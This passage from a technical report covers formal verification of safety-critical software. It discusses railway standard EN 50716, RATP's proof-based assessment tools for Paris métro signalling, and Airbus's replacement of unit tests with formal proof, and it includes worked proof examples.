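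EN 50716, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), replaces both. CENELEC gave national standards bodies until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting standards, and a notice in the Slovak edition cancels EN 50128 from that day. The withdrawal has little effect on trains already running, because EN 50716 applies in full only to new software and major modifications, and suppliers can treat software developed under any version of EN 50128 as compliant.

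The foreword to EN 50716 lists the significant changes since EN 50128:2011. They include a new clause of guidance on modelling, in a non-binding annex, but no stricter rule on formal proof. The clause describes how engineers can state a safety property in a modelling language and prove that a model has it, and how a verifier can build a separate model to check the designers' work. It also suggests using two different tools for the same job, much as Matra did with its translators on Line 14, which reduces the evidence needed for each tool.

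Under the clause, models can make some activities less necessary, "particularly when using formal proofs". This might help a supplier argue for less testing, but the clause doesn't list the activities a supplier may drop.

### Five marks

EN 50716 has five software levels, from Basic Integrity at the bottom up to SIL 4. It gives each technique one of five marks at each level. The recommendations are the same at SIL 1 and 2, and again at SIL 3 and 4.

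| Mark | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| M | Mandatory | Testing of components at SIL 3 and 4 |
| HR | Highly recommended: a developer who leaves it out must record the reason for using alternatives, unless an approved combination covers the choice | Formal proof of components at SIL 3 and 4 |
| R | Recommended: a weaker mark, for techniques that can form part of a package | Formal proof of components at SIL 1 and 2 |
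| – | No recommendation either way | Formal proof of configuration data at SIL 1 and 2 |
| NR | Not recommended: a developer who uses it must record the reason | Machine learning in the software's architecture at SIL 1 to 4 |

An "approved combination" is a set of techniques that CENELEC has listed as sufficient for a given activity. A developer who uses one doesn't have to justify leaving out the other highly recommended techniques.

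Formal techniques are highly recommended in three activities, and in each a developer can comply without them.

Formal methods are HR for modelling from SIL 1 to SIL 4, but so are nine other techniques, including data flow diagrams, decision tables and state machines. Although this mark sounds stronger than the one for proof, a developer who models the software has to choose only one of the ten, and a diagram of the software's states, with arrows for the permitted changes, is enough.

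For checking components, the separate pieces of a program, formal proof is recommended (R) at SIL 1 and 2 and highly recommended (HR) at SIL 3 and 4. The approved combinations of techniques at SIL 3 and 4 include one with formal proof and one without.

For configuration data, such as the layout of a particular line, formal proof of correctness is highly recommended (HR) at SIL 3 and 4, but neither of the two approved combinations of techniques includes it. One consists of specifying the data in tables, functional testing, checklists and formal design reviews. "Formal" here means that the review follows a set procedure, so this combination involves no mathematics. RATP's checks on Line 14 found a great many errors in this kind of data, so CENELEC had good reason to ask for more.

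### A SIL 4 component with no proof

These are the marks for checking components:

| Technique | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | R | HR |
| Static analysis | HR | HR |
| Dynamic analysis and testing | HR | M |
| Metrics, such as measures of complexity | R | R |
| Test coverage for code | HR | HR |
| Performance testing | HR | HR |
| Interface testing | HR | HR |

Suppose a supplier is writing a SIL 4 component that decides whether a train may move. As in the earlier example, s is the distance the train would cover in the next cycle and r is the distance remaining before its limit. The component permits the movement only if s ≤ r and its latest message from the trackside computer is no more than three cycles old.

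The supplier first records in the software quality assurance plan that it will use static analysis, dynamic testing and test coverage, which is an approved combination for SIL 3 and 4. The plan does not have to mention formal proof or explain why the supplier isn't using it.

The next step is static analysis, in which a tool checks that the program can reach every line and that every variable has a value before the program uses it. Engineers also read the code together and consider what would happen if parts of it failed.

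The supplier then runs the component. Testing at the boundaries is highly recommended, so the tester sets r to zero and tries s = 0 and s = 1, then sends messages that are three and four cycles old. The test with r = 0 and s = 1 would expose the s ≤ r + 1 mistake from the earlier example.

Finally, the supplier measures test coverage. One acceptable choice is to show that the tests have made every decision come out both true and false and have exercised the conditions inside it. Four tests are enough for this component, covering each combination of an acceptable or excessive distance with a fresh or stale message.

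The independent assessor checks that the supplier did all this work properly. If the supplier also follows the rest of the standard, including tests of the assembled program, its SIL 4 software complies without any formal proof.

The other approved combination at SIL 3 and 4 is formal proof, dynamic testing and test coverage. The supplier would prove, for every whole-number value of s, r and the message's age, that the component permits a movement only when both conditions hold. The supplier would then also run the tests and measure coverage.

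Proof therefore replaces static analysis in this combination, so the combination won't attract a supplier who wants to save money. Tools do much of the static analysis automatically, whereas proof needs a formal specification and people who can write one. The large saving on Line 14 came from dropping unit and integration tests, but EN 50716 makes component testing mandatory at SIL 3 and 4 whichever combination the supplier picks.

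The supplier may collect coverage while testing the assembled program. The standard at most highly recommends the specific methods it lists under "dynamic analysis and testing", so the supplier can justify others. A supplier with a complete proof may therefore be able to reduce its separate component tests. The size of the reduction depends on what the assessor accepts, because the standard has no approved combination in which proof replaces testing.

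### What the HR mark does achieve

The mark is most useful to a supplier that already wants to use proof. When a supplier uses an approved combination, the assessor "shall accept" the techniques as valid and may check only whether the supplier applied them correctly. An assessor who distrusts the B method can't demand conventional static analysis in its place. The suppliers of SACEM had no such assurance from their special committee. In aviation terms, the railway standard gives certification credit for using proof in place of static analysis, but not in place of tests.

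The duty to record a reason does less to promote proof than it might seem. It applies when a supplier departs from the approved combinations, for example by relying on tests and coverage with neither static analysis nor proof. The supplier must then justify its choice in writing, and the assessor may still refuse it. The easiest way to avoid this is to add static analysis, which brings the supplier back to an approved combination. The rule therefore pushes a reluctant supplier towards static analysis, which is cheaper than proof.

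Its force also depends on the assessor. Every project from SIL 1 upwards must have one, whom either the supplier or the customer may appoint. The assessor may work for the supplier if he or she is organisationally independent of the project. An operator that wants proof could appoint a demanding assessor, but it would do better to require proof in the contract, since otherwise no assessor can reject the approved combination for lacking proof.

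There seems to be no published survey of how often suppliers at SIL 3 and 4 choose proof, so any effect of the mark on practice has to be inferred. GEC Alsthom and Matra were both using B, in Paris and Calcutta, before the European railway software standard existed, which counts against a large effect. In its 2023 description of formal methods, CENELEC says that establishing a property for all possible inputs is "rarely done in practice today", except for the critical components of safety-critical systems. It attributes this to the enormous complexity of real systems.

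This is only weak evidence about SIL 4, because the exception covers much of the software at that level and the evidence comes from a general description of the technique, not a count of projects. A fair test would compare suppliers whose customers asked for proof with suppliers who only had to meet the standard. The second group could choose between two approved combinations that differ only in whether they include proof or static analysis, and it is hard to see why most of them would have chosen proof.

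## Formal verification in railway signalling after Line 14

France overhauled its authorisation of urban railways in 2002, as RATP was starting to modernise the older métro lines. The new regime began with *Loi n° 2002-3 du 3 janvier 2002* (2002), a transport safety law. According to the Assemblée nationale's report on the bill, one article extends safety control to guided public transport, which includes métros and trams. A new line now needs the state's permission, a complete safety demonstration, a comparison with existing systems and an assessor from outside the project, but it doesn't need formal proof.

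### At least as safe as before

The central rule, which French engineers call by the acronym GAME, is that a new system must be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to what already exists. Under *Décret n° 2017-440 du 30 mars 2017* (2017), the benchmark is either the existing level of safety or that of systems with a comparable function. Both benchmarks take account of operating experience and advances in good practice.

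According to STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the state's technical service for cableways and guided transport, designers must first comply with any binding technical regulation. Beyond that, they can follow recognised standards, compare the project with a similar system in service, analyse the risk of each possible accident, or combine these approaches. They can't offset a higher risk of derailment with fewer accidents to single pedestrians, or count the safety benefit of people switching from the roads to the métro.

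A new driverless line that has to be as safe as Line 14, whose software Matra proved, does not necessarily need proved software itself. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » (Globalement Au Moins Équivalent)* (2011) explains that the obligation is to compare levels of safety, not necessarily the systems themselves. A supplier could cite Line 14 as its reference and still rely on testing, provided the assessor and the state accepted the evidence. It would be easier still to follow the railway software standard, which has an approved combination of techniques that does not include proof.

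### RATP's own assessment

The transport authority that applies for authorisation appoints the assessor, who must be independent of the owner, the project manager, the builder and the operator. RATP operates the métro, so its engineers can't be assessors there. But RATP kept the software assessment laboratory it set up around the time of SACEM, and the laboratory still checks safety-critical software before it goes into service.

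Bonvoisin explains that RATP, given its experience with such systems, still wanted to make up its own mind. The legal assessor judges whether a project conforms to the regulations, the standards and the state of the art, and what level of safety it reaches. RATP's engineers look for unsafe behaviour in the software and data that will actually run. *Formal methods for Safety Assessment of Critical Software at RATP* (Dmitrieva, 2014) describes their work as checking suppliers' safety cases and adding analyses wherever a supplier's method looks weak. RATP's laboratory had 30 staff in 2014. Few operators can have a comparable team, and those without one must rely on the supplier and the appointed assessor.

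RATP needed the laboratory more once it could no longer demand proof from its suppliers. In the early 2000s, only Alstom and Siemens, which had taken over Matra Transport, were building signalling with B, and European rules required fair competition for public contracts. RATP's tenders therefore accepted B or another method with "an equivalent proving capacity", which the bidder had to demonstrate. According to Blanc and Ordioni's *HLL Tutorial* (2019), RATP had to drop even this clause. Dmitrieva writes that forcing suppliers to use formal methods would favour some of them, so RATP may only encourage proof.

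This is RATP's reading of the law, and Bonvoisin cites no court ruling to support it. Another operator might be able to defend a proof requirement if several suppliers could meet it. RATP still wanted proof but could no longer require it, so the years after 2000 are a useful test of where the demand for proof came from.

### Why B did not suit interlockings

An interlocking is the logic that stops a signaller from setting conflicting routes. In Paris it was built from relays, which are electrically operated switches. RATP began replacing it in 2001 because the installations were ageing and production of the relays was under threat. The replacement was a computerised interlocking from Thales whose logic was written as Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places to represent changes of state.

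RATP tried modelling the principles of interlocking in B but judged the language "not fully adequate", according to Bonvoisin. B was far too different from what signalling engineers knew, and no supplier built computerised interlockings with it, so even a perfect B model would have had no proof connecting it to the code in the supplier's product.

RATP turned to model checking the supplier's own design, and tried this out with Thales, the tool company Prover Technology and the research laboratory Verimag. Behnia, Mammar and colleagues (2008), in *Industrialising A Proof-based Verification Approach Of Computerised Interlocking Systems*, report a proof that the interlocking already running on Line 3bis could not cause a collision or a derailment. They put more emphasis on cost than on safety. Decades of experience had shown that intensive testing "is a very safe approach", but it was very expensive.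 The project added features to Prover's tool so that its proofs could replace testing in SIL 4 qualification.

### A junction with two routes

An invented junction shows how such a proof works. Trains arrive on route A or route B and continue on the same track, so the two entry signals must never be green together. In each cycle the interlocking works with eight true/false values:

- A and B: whether each route is active
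- G and H: whether the signal for A, and the signal for B, is green
- a and b: whether the signaller is requesting each route
- x and y: whether a message has arrived to release each route

The engineer first writes the logic as equations, in which a prime marks the value in the next cycle:

A′ = (A and not x) or (a and not B)

B′ = (B and not y) or (b and not A)

G′ = A

H′ = B

A route stays active until its release arrives, and a request succeeds only if the other route is inactive. Each signal follows its route one cycle later. At the start, both routes are inactive and both signals are red. The safety property, which must hold in every cycle, is:

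not (G and H)

The next step uses a SAT solver, a program that takes a formula in true/false variables and either finds values that make it true or establishes that there are none. The engineer makes a copy of the equations for each of the first few cycles and asks the solver for values that obey them and turn both signals green. There are none for cycles 0 and 1, but there are for cycle 2. The signaller requests both routes in cycle 0, when neither is active, so both become active in cycle 1 and both signals are green in cycle 2. The engineer corrects the logic by giving A priority when the two requests coincide:

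B′ = (B and not y) or (b and not A and not a)

The solver now finds no violation in cycle 2, or in the first hundred cycles if the engineer asks for that many, but all later cycles remain unchecked.

To cover them, the engineer must prove an inductive step, which starts from any cycle n instead of the initial state. The step is that if the signals are not both green in cycle n, they are not both green in cycle n + 1. The solver finds a counterexample in which both routes are active in cycle n while both signals are red. The corrected logic can never reach that state, but the property mentions only signals, so it does not rule the state out.

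One remedy is to assume that the property holds for two cycles in a row. If the signals are not both green in cycle n + 1, then the routes were not both active in cycle n. For both signals to be green in cycle n + 2, both routes would have to be active in cycle n + 1, and there are only four ways this could happen:

- Both routes stayed active, but they were not both active in cycle n.
- A stayed active and B became active, but B can't do so while A is active.
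- B stayed active and A became active, but A can't do so while B is active.
- Both became active, but the new rule refuses B when the signaller also requests A.

The solver finds no values for which two consecutive safe cycles are followed by an unsafe one. The property holds in cycles 0 and 1, so it also holds in cycle 2 and every cycle after that. Engineers call this k-induction, where k is the number of consecutive cycles assumed safe, here two. The other remedy is to first prove a helpful fact, such as that the routes are never both active, and add it to the assumptions.

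The proof shows that the two signals are never green together, but trains can still collide. Suppose the release for route A arrives while a train from A is still on the junction. Route B can then become active, its signal can turn green, and a train from B can hit the train from A. The engineer has to assume that a release arrives only after the train has left, and someone has to justify that assumption separately.

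One property that Dmitrieva gives as an example forbids the interlocking from moving a set of points while a train is approaching. In the simple version, any train in the section before the signal counts as approaching. In the fuller version, it counts only if the signal is also green or a timer is running. Dmitrieva comments that such properties are high-level but need a rather complex model of the railway around the interlocking.

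Size also limits verification, as it does in model checking generally. A SAT solver helps because it works on the equations without listing every state, but *Decomposing the Verification of Interlocking Systems* (2023) still treats the explosion in the number of states as a limit on automatic verification.

### PERF and OVADO

RATP asked Prover Technology to turn the method into Prover Certifier, a toolkit fit for SIL 4 work, which RATP provided to suppliers that did not use B. Thales applied it to interlockings, and Ansaldo applied it to the trackside computers of Line 3. Both added the proof without changing how they usually developed software. CLEARSY's *Formal verification of RATP interlocking systems* adds that the company helped RATP check Thales's proofs for Line 1.

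From 2010 RATP also used the approach for its own assessments, calling it PERF ("Proof Executed over a Retro-engineered Formal model"). A translator converts the supplier's finished software into a common modelling language, HLL. The source can be a Petri net, C or Ada code, or a model in SCADE, a graphical language for control software. RATP's engineers also write the safety properties and their assumptions about the surroundings in HLL. The tools then reduce everything to true/false variables, as in the junction example, and pass it to a solver.

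PERF requires little cooperation from the supplier. Halchin (2019) lists among its challenges adapting to each supplier's methods and languages and leaving the source code unmodified. RATP can also use the PERF tools to prove that a SCADE model and the code generated from it behave identically.

An error in the tools could produce a false proof, so RATP runs two different translators and proves that their results are equivalent. A solver that finds no violation has no counterexample to show, so it writes a log of its reasoning, which a separate program checks.

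On Line 13, for example, writing a requirement formally exposed a small mismatch between the specification and the code. The requirement for the on-board software states that the train's required direction of travel is "cab A leading" at start-up, but a note in Dmitrieva's formal version records that the code started with cab B. The engineer put the code's value into the property, so the proof alone would not have exposed the mismatch.

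Bonvoisin claims that PERF has revealed unsafe bugs every time RATP has used it, after the supplier's own validation had missed them. If so, suppliers' processes were regularly letting unsafe faults through, which is a stronger argument for proof than SACEM alone provides. But RATP is judging its own method, and Bonvoisin doesn't say how many bugs PERF found or how serious they were. RATP's second check on Line 14, which used testing against models, also found faults, so some of the benefit probably comes from having another competent team look at the software.

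PERF's first use on a system costs about as much as conventional assessment, because engineers have to adapt the tools to the supplier's method. Later versions of the system are much cheaper to assess, since the engineers can rerun the proofs. Bonvoisin estimates that replacing validation tests with proof after development cut the overall validation workload by roughly 25%.

The approach also has practical limits. Blanc and Ordioni warn that proofs can be long or end without an answer, that the translators are not easy to use on handwritten C and Ada, and that the work requires strong skills. Three years earlier, Bonvoisin had declared that the skills problem was over.

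The team also tried to formally verify the function that tracks where the trains are. The description of the track for one of the five trackside computers on Line 5 came to 150,000 lines of HLL. The team replaced this description with general constraints, such as "each switch lies on only one track section", and checked that the data for Lines 1 and 5 satisfied them.

OVADO, another RATP tool, checks track data. For SACEM and Line 14, RATP had written separate data checkers for each project, which proved hard to maintain. OVADO began as a tool for Line 13, and RATP redesigned it in 2009 to work on any line. Engineers write each rule in the B language, and the tool checks the data against it. It also checks that the supplier has correctly converted the data into the form that the computers load. By 2016 RATP had used it on Lines 1, 3, 5 and 9.

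### Paris from 2009 to 2019

Bonvoisin lists the Paris systems on which either the supplier or RATP used formal proof. Between 2009 and 2014 they were:

| Year | System | Supplier's method | Use of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2010 | Two interlockings, Line 1 | Petri nets | Safety case |
| 2010 | On-board computers, Line 3 | B | Safety case |
| 2010 | Trackside computers, Line 3 | SCADE | Safety case |
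| 2011 | Driverless control, Line 1 | B | Safety case |
| 2011–2012 | Two interlockings, Line 12 | Petri nets | Safety case |
| 2011 | Interlocking, Line 8 | Petri nets | Safety case |
| 2013 | Interlocking, Line 4 | Petri nets | Safety case |
| 2013 | Trackside computers, Line 5 | B | Safety case |
| 2013 | On-board computers, Line 5 | SCADE | RATP's assessment |
| 2014 | Train control, Line 13 | SCADE | RATP's assessment |

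Proof remained common in Paris after the tender clause was dropped, but for different reasons. Siemens and Alstom already used the B method. Thales and Ansaldo did their proofs with a toolkit that RATP had procured. RATP did the proof itself for the last two systems in the table.

Blanc and Ordioni give 515,000 lines of B for Line 1 and 323,000 for the trackside computers of Line 5. They give 500,000 for Line 14, over four times Matra's own count, so their figures are more reliable for comparing lines than as absolute sizes.

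RATP later stopped favouring computerised interlockings because commercial computers would last 20 years at most and the software tied it to one supplier. RATP instead developed a relay interlocking called PHPI and adapted PERF to read the circuit diagrams. The first installation was due in 2016 with traditional validation, and Bonvoisin expected the first one validated by proof to follow by 2019. According to Blanc and Ordioni, PHPI first entered passenger service in 2018.

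RATP also wanted to prove the safety of the whole system, partly because its newer lines can combine on-board and trackside equipment from different suppliers. Experts had reviewed some of the safety constraints between the parts, but because of trade secrecy, nobody had documented the reasons for them. In 2016 RATP, working with ClearSy and Siemens, began proving these constraints with Event-B, a version of B for whole systems. In 2019 Blanc and Ordioni described the complete proof as still in progress.

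### How far proof spread

Formal verification has spread well beyond Line 14, mostly through a few French firms. ClearSy had already used Event-B for a new train-control system on the New York subway before it began RATP's system-level project. RATP's laboratory also worked for outside clients. Dmitrieva lists assignments as independent safety assessor, including formal verification of interlockings, for Stockholm's transport operator and an unnamed American city's transport authority. For RFF, which owned the French main-line network, the laboratory proved safety properties of about 150,000 lines of handwritten Ada that control train movements by radio.

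*Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Lecomte, Servat and Pouzancre, 2007) describes the autopilot for the airport shuttle at Roissy, which ClearSy wrote for Siemens. At 150,000 lines, it was the largest B program at that time. The paper also covers a much smaller project, a SIL 3 controller for platform doors on Line 13, whose model had 3,500 lines of B and about 1,000 proof obligations. The tool proved 90% of these automatically, and engineers proved the rest in two days.

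ClearSy chose B for this controller to cope with a tight schedule, so here the demand for it came from the developer. But the company had no qualified translator from B to the controller's language, so it still had to test the code. The controller served about 96,000 trains in eight months without a fault. With 95% confidence, this shows only that its failure rate is below about one per 32,000 trains.

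Siemens and Alstom also had commercial reasons to continue with B. Lecomte reported in 2009 that the two firms had 80% of the world metro market and reused their B models from one metro to the next. Siemens had built a tool that wrote much of the refinement semi-automatically, which brought the cost of safety-critical software close to that of ordinary software. These claims come from a company that sells B tools, and the 80% is the firms' market share, not the share of signalling that uses proved software.

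Other evidence suggests that proof is still a minority practice. Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French technical reference publisher, describes the use of formal methods as booming but marginal by lines of code, though its description covers software in general.

Lecomte explains that security standards for smart-card chips require developers to formally verify the security policy for grades EAL5+ and above. A railway supplier, by contrast, can reach SIL 4 without formal verification. Chip makers initially sought EAL5+ mainly for marketing, because their customers valued it.

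Railway signalling still enters service without formal proof in the supplier's evidence, even in Paris. The suppliers of the Line 5 on-board computers and the Line 13 train control validated their software in their own ways, and RATP's proofs were a separate check. *B-PERFect*, a paper on extending PERF to software built in B, states that RATP assesses all its safety-critical systems before deployment and uses PERF "whenever possible". Another operator could have put the same software into service on the supplier's evidence and the assessor's report, without any proof.

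## Airbus: replacing unit tests with proof

Airbus turned to proof because of the cost of testing. Its engineers began proving some of their avionics software in 2002 under DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the aviation software standard, which provided for verification by reviews, analyses and tests.

The problem seems to have been cost rather than safety. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013), whose co-authors include an Airbus certification expert, reports no deaths since 1992 attributed to software that failed to implement its requirements. It also reports that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development activities. *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, 2018), an Airbus paper, puts verification at about 70% of the company's avionics development costs, a share that was still growing.

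Unit testing accounted for a good part of this. An engineer read the low-level requirement for one function, usually written in informal pseudo-code, and worked out by hand which inputs to try and which outputs to expect. Colleagues then reviewed the tests to check that the engineer had understood the requirement. The team repeated this for every C function and assembly routine, and ran the tests on the target hardware.

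Proof cuts this cost only if it replaces some of the tests, and the SACEM supplier had both proved and tested its software. Airbus's engineers wanted to avoid this duplication from the start. In *Applying Formal Proof Techniques to Avionics Software*, Randimbivololona, Souyris and colleagues (1999) required that proof be used "in replacement (not in addition)" of the most tedious and expensive tests, and that ordinary software developers be able to use the tool.

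Their tool was Caveat, which the CEA, the French atomic energy commission, had developed for checking C programs. They tried it on three pieces of avionics code:

- The first computed ten on/off outputs from 32 on/off inputs, and at least one output always had to be on. Caveat proved this automatically. The inputs alone have about 4.3 billion combinations.
- The second checked files before loading them into an on-board computer, for example by rejecting names longer than 49 characters. Caveat proved all 20 required properties, and the engineers estimated a time saving of about 20% over testing.
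- The third interpreted individual bits from a hardware register. The proof needed no hardware, whereas engineers would normally have tested this code on the real computer.

The 20% figure is an estimate for one function, made by people who wanted the method to succeed, so it is weak evidence about a whole program. The trial gave more convincing evidence about training, since a week was enough for a software engineer to start doing proofs.

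### Unit proof, step by step

Airbus calls the method unit proof, after the unit tests it replaces. The engineers work on one C function at a time:

1. During detailed design, an engineer writes the low-level requirement as a contract. It has a precondition, which the function may assume, and a postcondition, which the function must deliver. The engineer also specifies which data the function may read and change.
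2. An engineer writes the function in C.
3. The tool extracts the flow of data from the code, and an engineer compares it with the design.
4. The tool combines the contract and the code into proof obligations and tries to prove them.
5. If an obligation remains, the engineer finds out whether the code is wrong or the prover is too weak. In the second case the engineer completes the proof interactively, by rewriting the formula or splitting it into cases.
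6. Engineers analyse the compiled code to check that the compiler has preserved what they proved about the source code.

If the function calls another function, the tool uses a stand-in for it, so each proof stays small.

An invented function that limits a command to a control surface shows how step 4 works. Let c be the deflection that the pilot requests, m the largest deflection allowed at the current speed, and r the result, all whole numbers of hundredths of a degree. The contract is:

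Precondition: m ≥ 0

Postcondition: −m ≤ r ≤ m

The code has three statements:

1. r = c
2. if r > m, then r = m
3. if r < −m, then r = −m

Caveat uses the weakest precondition technique, developed by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. It starts from the postcondition and works backwards through the code. For each statement, it calculates the least that must be true beforehand for the required condition to be true afterwards. For an assignment, it replaces the variable in the condition with the assigned value. For an "if", it considers both branches.

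**Statement 3.** If r < −m, the program sets r to −m. The postcondition becomes −m ≤ −m ≤ m, which is true exactly when m ≥ 0. If r ≥ −m, the program leaves r alone, and only r ≤ m remains to be shown. The condition before statement 3 is therefore:

(if r < −m then m ≥ 0) and (if r ≥ −m then r ≤ m)

**Statement 2.** If r > m, the program sets r to m. Replacing r with m in the last condition gives "if m < −m then m ≥ 0" and "if m ≥ −m then m ≤ m". The second is always true. The first is true exactly when m ≥ 0, because m < −m only for negative m. If r ≤ m, the program leaves r alone, and only the first half of the last condition remains. The condition before statement 2 is therefore:

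(if r > m then m ≥ 0) and (if r ≤ m and r < −m then m ≥ 0)

**Statement 1.** The program sets r to c, so c replaces r:

(if c > m then m ≥ 0) and (if c ≤ m and c < −m then m ≥ 0)

The proof obligation is to show that the precondition implies this formula. It does, because m ≥ 0 makes both halves true whatever the value of c. The function therefore meets its contract for every command and every non-negative limit.

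If the engineer had forgotten the precondition, the proof would have failed and left this formula unproved. The formula is false for any negative m, so the engineer would see what was missing. Someone must then show that no other part of the program passes a negative limit to the function.

Loops are harder to verify because the number of passes isn't known in advance. The engineer has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true on every pass, much like the invariants in the B method. Avionics code suits the technique because its loops are mostly simple, such as a search through a table.

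### Credit before there was a rule

DO-178B briefly mentioned formal methods as one possible "alternative method" but did not set out when a proof could replace a test. Moy and Ledinot explain that unit proof diverged from the standard, so Airbus treated it as an alternative method of compliance and worked with the certification authorities to get it authorised. Airbus had to settle several technical questions before it could leave out the unit tests.

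The authorities had to be able to trust the tool. DO-178B's procedure for this, tool qualification, was fairly light for a tool that only checks code and can't insert errors into it. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels et al., 2009) describes how a company defines a set of representative cases and checks that the tool gives the expected result for each. Caveat passed this qualification.

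Structural coverage was harder because a proof doesn't run the code. A proof shows that the property in the contract holds for every input, but the contract may omit required behavior. A function that always returned zero would satisfy the postcondition in the example, since zero is always within the limits. A complete contract would require r = c when c is within the limits, r = m when c is above them, and r = −m when c is below them. These three cases cover every possible command and never overlap.

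Airbus argued to the authorities that its contracts were complete in this sense. The tool proved that each contract specified a behaviour for all possible inputs, and engineers checked by hand that each one gave a value for every output. A separate manual review checked for unreachable code.

The third question was about the compiler. Unit tests run the compiled program, so they would reveal many compiler errors, but Caveat analyzes only the C code. Proofs about source code therefore need either an analysis of the compiled code or a verified compiler, one mathematically proven to produce code that behaves as the source does.

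The authorities accepted these arguments. Wiels and colleagues confirm that Airbus obtained certification credit for formal methods on the software of the A380, its largest airliner. Airbus also used unit proof on parts of the software for the A350 airliner and the A400M military transport. The official rules followed in December 2011, when DO-178C was published with a supplement on formal methods.

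Airbus kept its other tests. The high-level requirements were still in ordinary language, so engineers tested the assembled program against them. Souyris and colleagues add that Airbus develops much of its flight-control hardware almost from scratch for a new aircraft, and that software tests help find the hardware's defects. They expected some testing on the real computer would always be necessary.

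### Analysers for time, memory and run-time errors

Unit proof doesn't show that the program finishes in time or has enough memory. Caveat's proofs also relied on the code having no run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or reading beyond the end of a table. If the code has such an error, its behaviour is undefined and a proof may no longer apply. Airbus checked these properties with other tools, all based on abstract interpretation.

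The first, aiT, calculates an upper limit on how long each task can take. It analyses the compiled program together with a model of the processor and its memory controller. Engineers fix the order of the tasks in the most critical programs in advance, so they can add up the limits and compare the total with the time available. If three tasks take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, they fit in a 10-millisecond cycle. But the limits may be too high. If they added up to 11 milliseconds for tasks that never take more than 9, the engineers would have to speed up a program that was already fast enough.

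StackAnalyzer calculates the most stack space (temporary working memory) that each task can use, so engineers can show that no task will exceed its allocation.

Astrée, a tool built by a team that included Cousot, looks for run-time errors in C code. *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* (Souyris and Delmas, 2007) describes a trial on an Airbus control program with about 200,000 lines and more than 10,000 global variables. Each run took about six hours, and the first gave 467 alarms. Adjusting the tool's settings reduced the number of alarms to 327.

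Many of the remaining alarms came from one function that interpolates between the entries of a table. It divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries, and Astrée could not establish that the entries always differed. The engineers set it to analyse each position in the table separately, which left 11 alarms. At least one was genuine, a conversion of a number too large for its type, though most compilers would handle it as the programmer intended.

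The engineers then eliminated the false alarms. They considered this essential, partly because an alarm can hide others. If x lies between 0 and 10 and the program calculates 1/x twice, Astrée warns only about the first division, because it assumes that the program stops there when x is zero. Souyris and Delmas regard the trial as a success for a non-expert user, though they found that users must understand the tool's principles. By 2009 Astrée had analysed programs of 500,000 lines.

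| Tool | What it establishes | Effect on testing |
|---|---|---|
| Caveat | Each C function meets its contract | Replaced unit tests |
| aiT | Longest running time of each task | Certification credit, but not as a substitute for tests |
| StackAnalyzer | Most stack memory that each task uses | Certification credit, but not as a substitute for tests |
| Astrée | No run-time errors in the whole program | Not counted as a substitute for tests, though engineers had partly relied on tests for this |

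The analysers were therefore easier to introduce than Caveat. When a tool replaces engineers' own reading and calculation, the company mainly has to qualify the tool, and the questions about coverage don't arise.

### Dassault: proof in place of human analysis

From 2004, Dassault Aviation, which makes the Falcon business jets, used proof experimentally for a different purpose. Its engineers wanted to show that the flight-control software was robust, meaning that it would keep working correctly when it received abnormal inputs. The software contains a few hundred assertions, most of which require a value to stay within a range. The engineers had found that designing tests to break these assertions was costly and inconclusive, so they justified each one by hand.

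They then did the job with Frama-C, a set of tools from the CEA for analysing C code. Abstract interpretation proved about 85% of the assertions, and deductive proof proved the rest. Setting up the analysis took an expert about one person-month, roughly the same effort as the manual analysis. The engineers had to repeat the manual analysis for every release of the software, but could rerun the proof almost automatically.

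Dassault therefore gained nothing on the first release and about a person-month on each later one. Over ten releases it would save roughly nine person-months, less the effort of revising the proof after major changes to the algorithms. Moy and Ledinot present the proof as a replacement for robustness testing, but they acknowledge that Dassault had never done this work by testing. The saving therefore doesn't show how the effort of proof compares with that of testing.

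At Airbus, too, much of the benefit came after the first release. Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, even counting the extra analysis of the compiled code, particularly because proof made maintenance easier. They give no figures for Airbus.

### Replacing Caveat

By 2010 Caveat was obsolete, but Airbus still maintained aircraft whose certification evidence included Caveat proofs. Airbus and the CEA decided to move to WP, the part of Frama-C that does deductive proof. By then Caveat was proving 96% of its proof obligations automatically, and Airbus wanted WP to do better on a benchmark of 16 modules.

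Correnson, who led much of the work at the CEA, reports in *From 80% to 99%* (2017) that the tool automatically proved less than half of the obligations in the first trials in 2011. On one function, it ran out of time before generating the obligations. The CEA offered Coq, a system in which specialists construct proofs by hand, but Airbus didn't want it. In 2012, the tool automatically proved between 35% and 100% of the benchmark's obligations, depending on the module. By 2016, it automatically proved at least 90% on every module reported, and it was deployed to Airbus's operational teams in 2017.

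As on Line 14, the economics depended on the prover completing nearly all the proofs automatically. Airbus didn't pay the whole cost of developing a prover that could do this. The CEA is a public body, and much of the earlier research on these tools took place in French and European public programmes. A company that had to pay for its own prover would have had a weaker case for replacing tests.

### Proof or test for each function

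Airbus then redesigned the whole process around formal contracts. Earlier projects had used proof "here and there", according to Brahmi and colleagues, and had saved little, partly because engineers spent so much effort preparing the tools' inputs. In the new process, which Airbus calls New Ways of Working, designers write every low-level requirement in a formal language, and a compiler turns it into either a contract for proof or the basis of a test. Developers can choose proof or tests for each function and switch later without altering the design. A configuration file records the choice, so every function gets one or the other.

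The 2018 paper includes a real example, a function that reports whether a data transfer has finished. It reads two bits from a hardware register, one for "busy" and one for "error". The contract has three cases:

- If the busy bit is set, return "busy".
- If the busy bit is clear and the error bit is set, return "error".
- If both bits are clear, return "OK".

The contract also requires the function to read the register exactly once. Under the old process, engineers could check hardware accesses like this only in integration tests. The new tools proved the whole contract automatically. For the component containing this function, people wrote 22% of the design, code and verification data, and tools generated the rest.

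Proof is available only for C code, so engineers still have to test assembly routines. A proof also lets them skip the review that compares a function's code with its requirement. Astrée now checks assumptions that the proofs depend on, including the absence of overflows, which closes a gap in the original method.

### Goals and results

Airbus aimed to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%, not the cost of the whole project. If those activities made up 40% of a project's cost, for example, reaching the goal would reduce the total by 30%.

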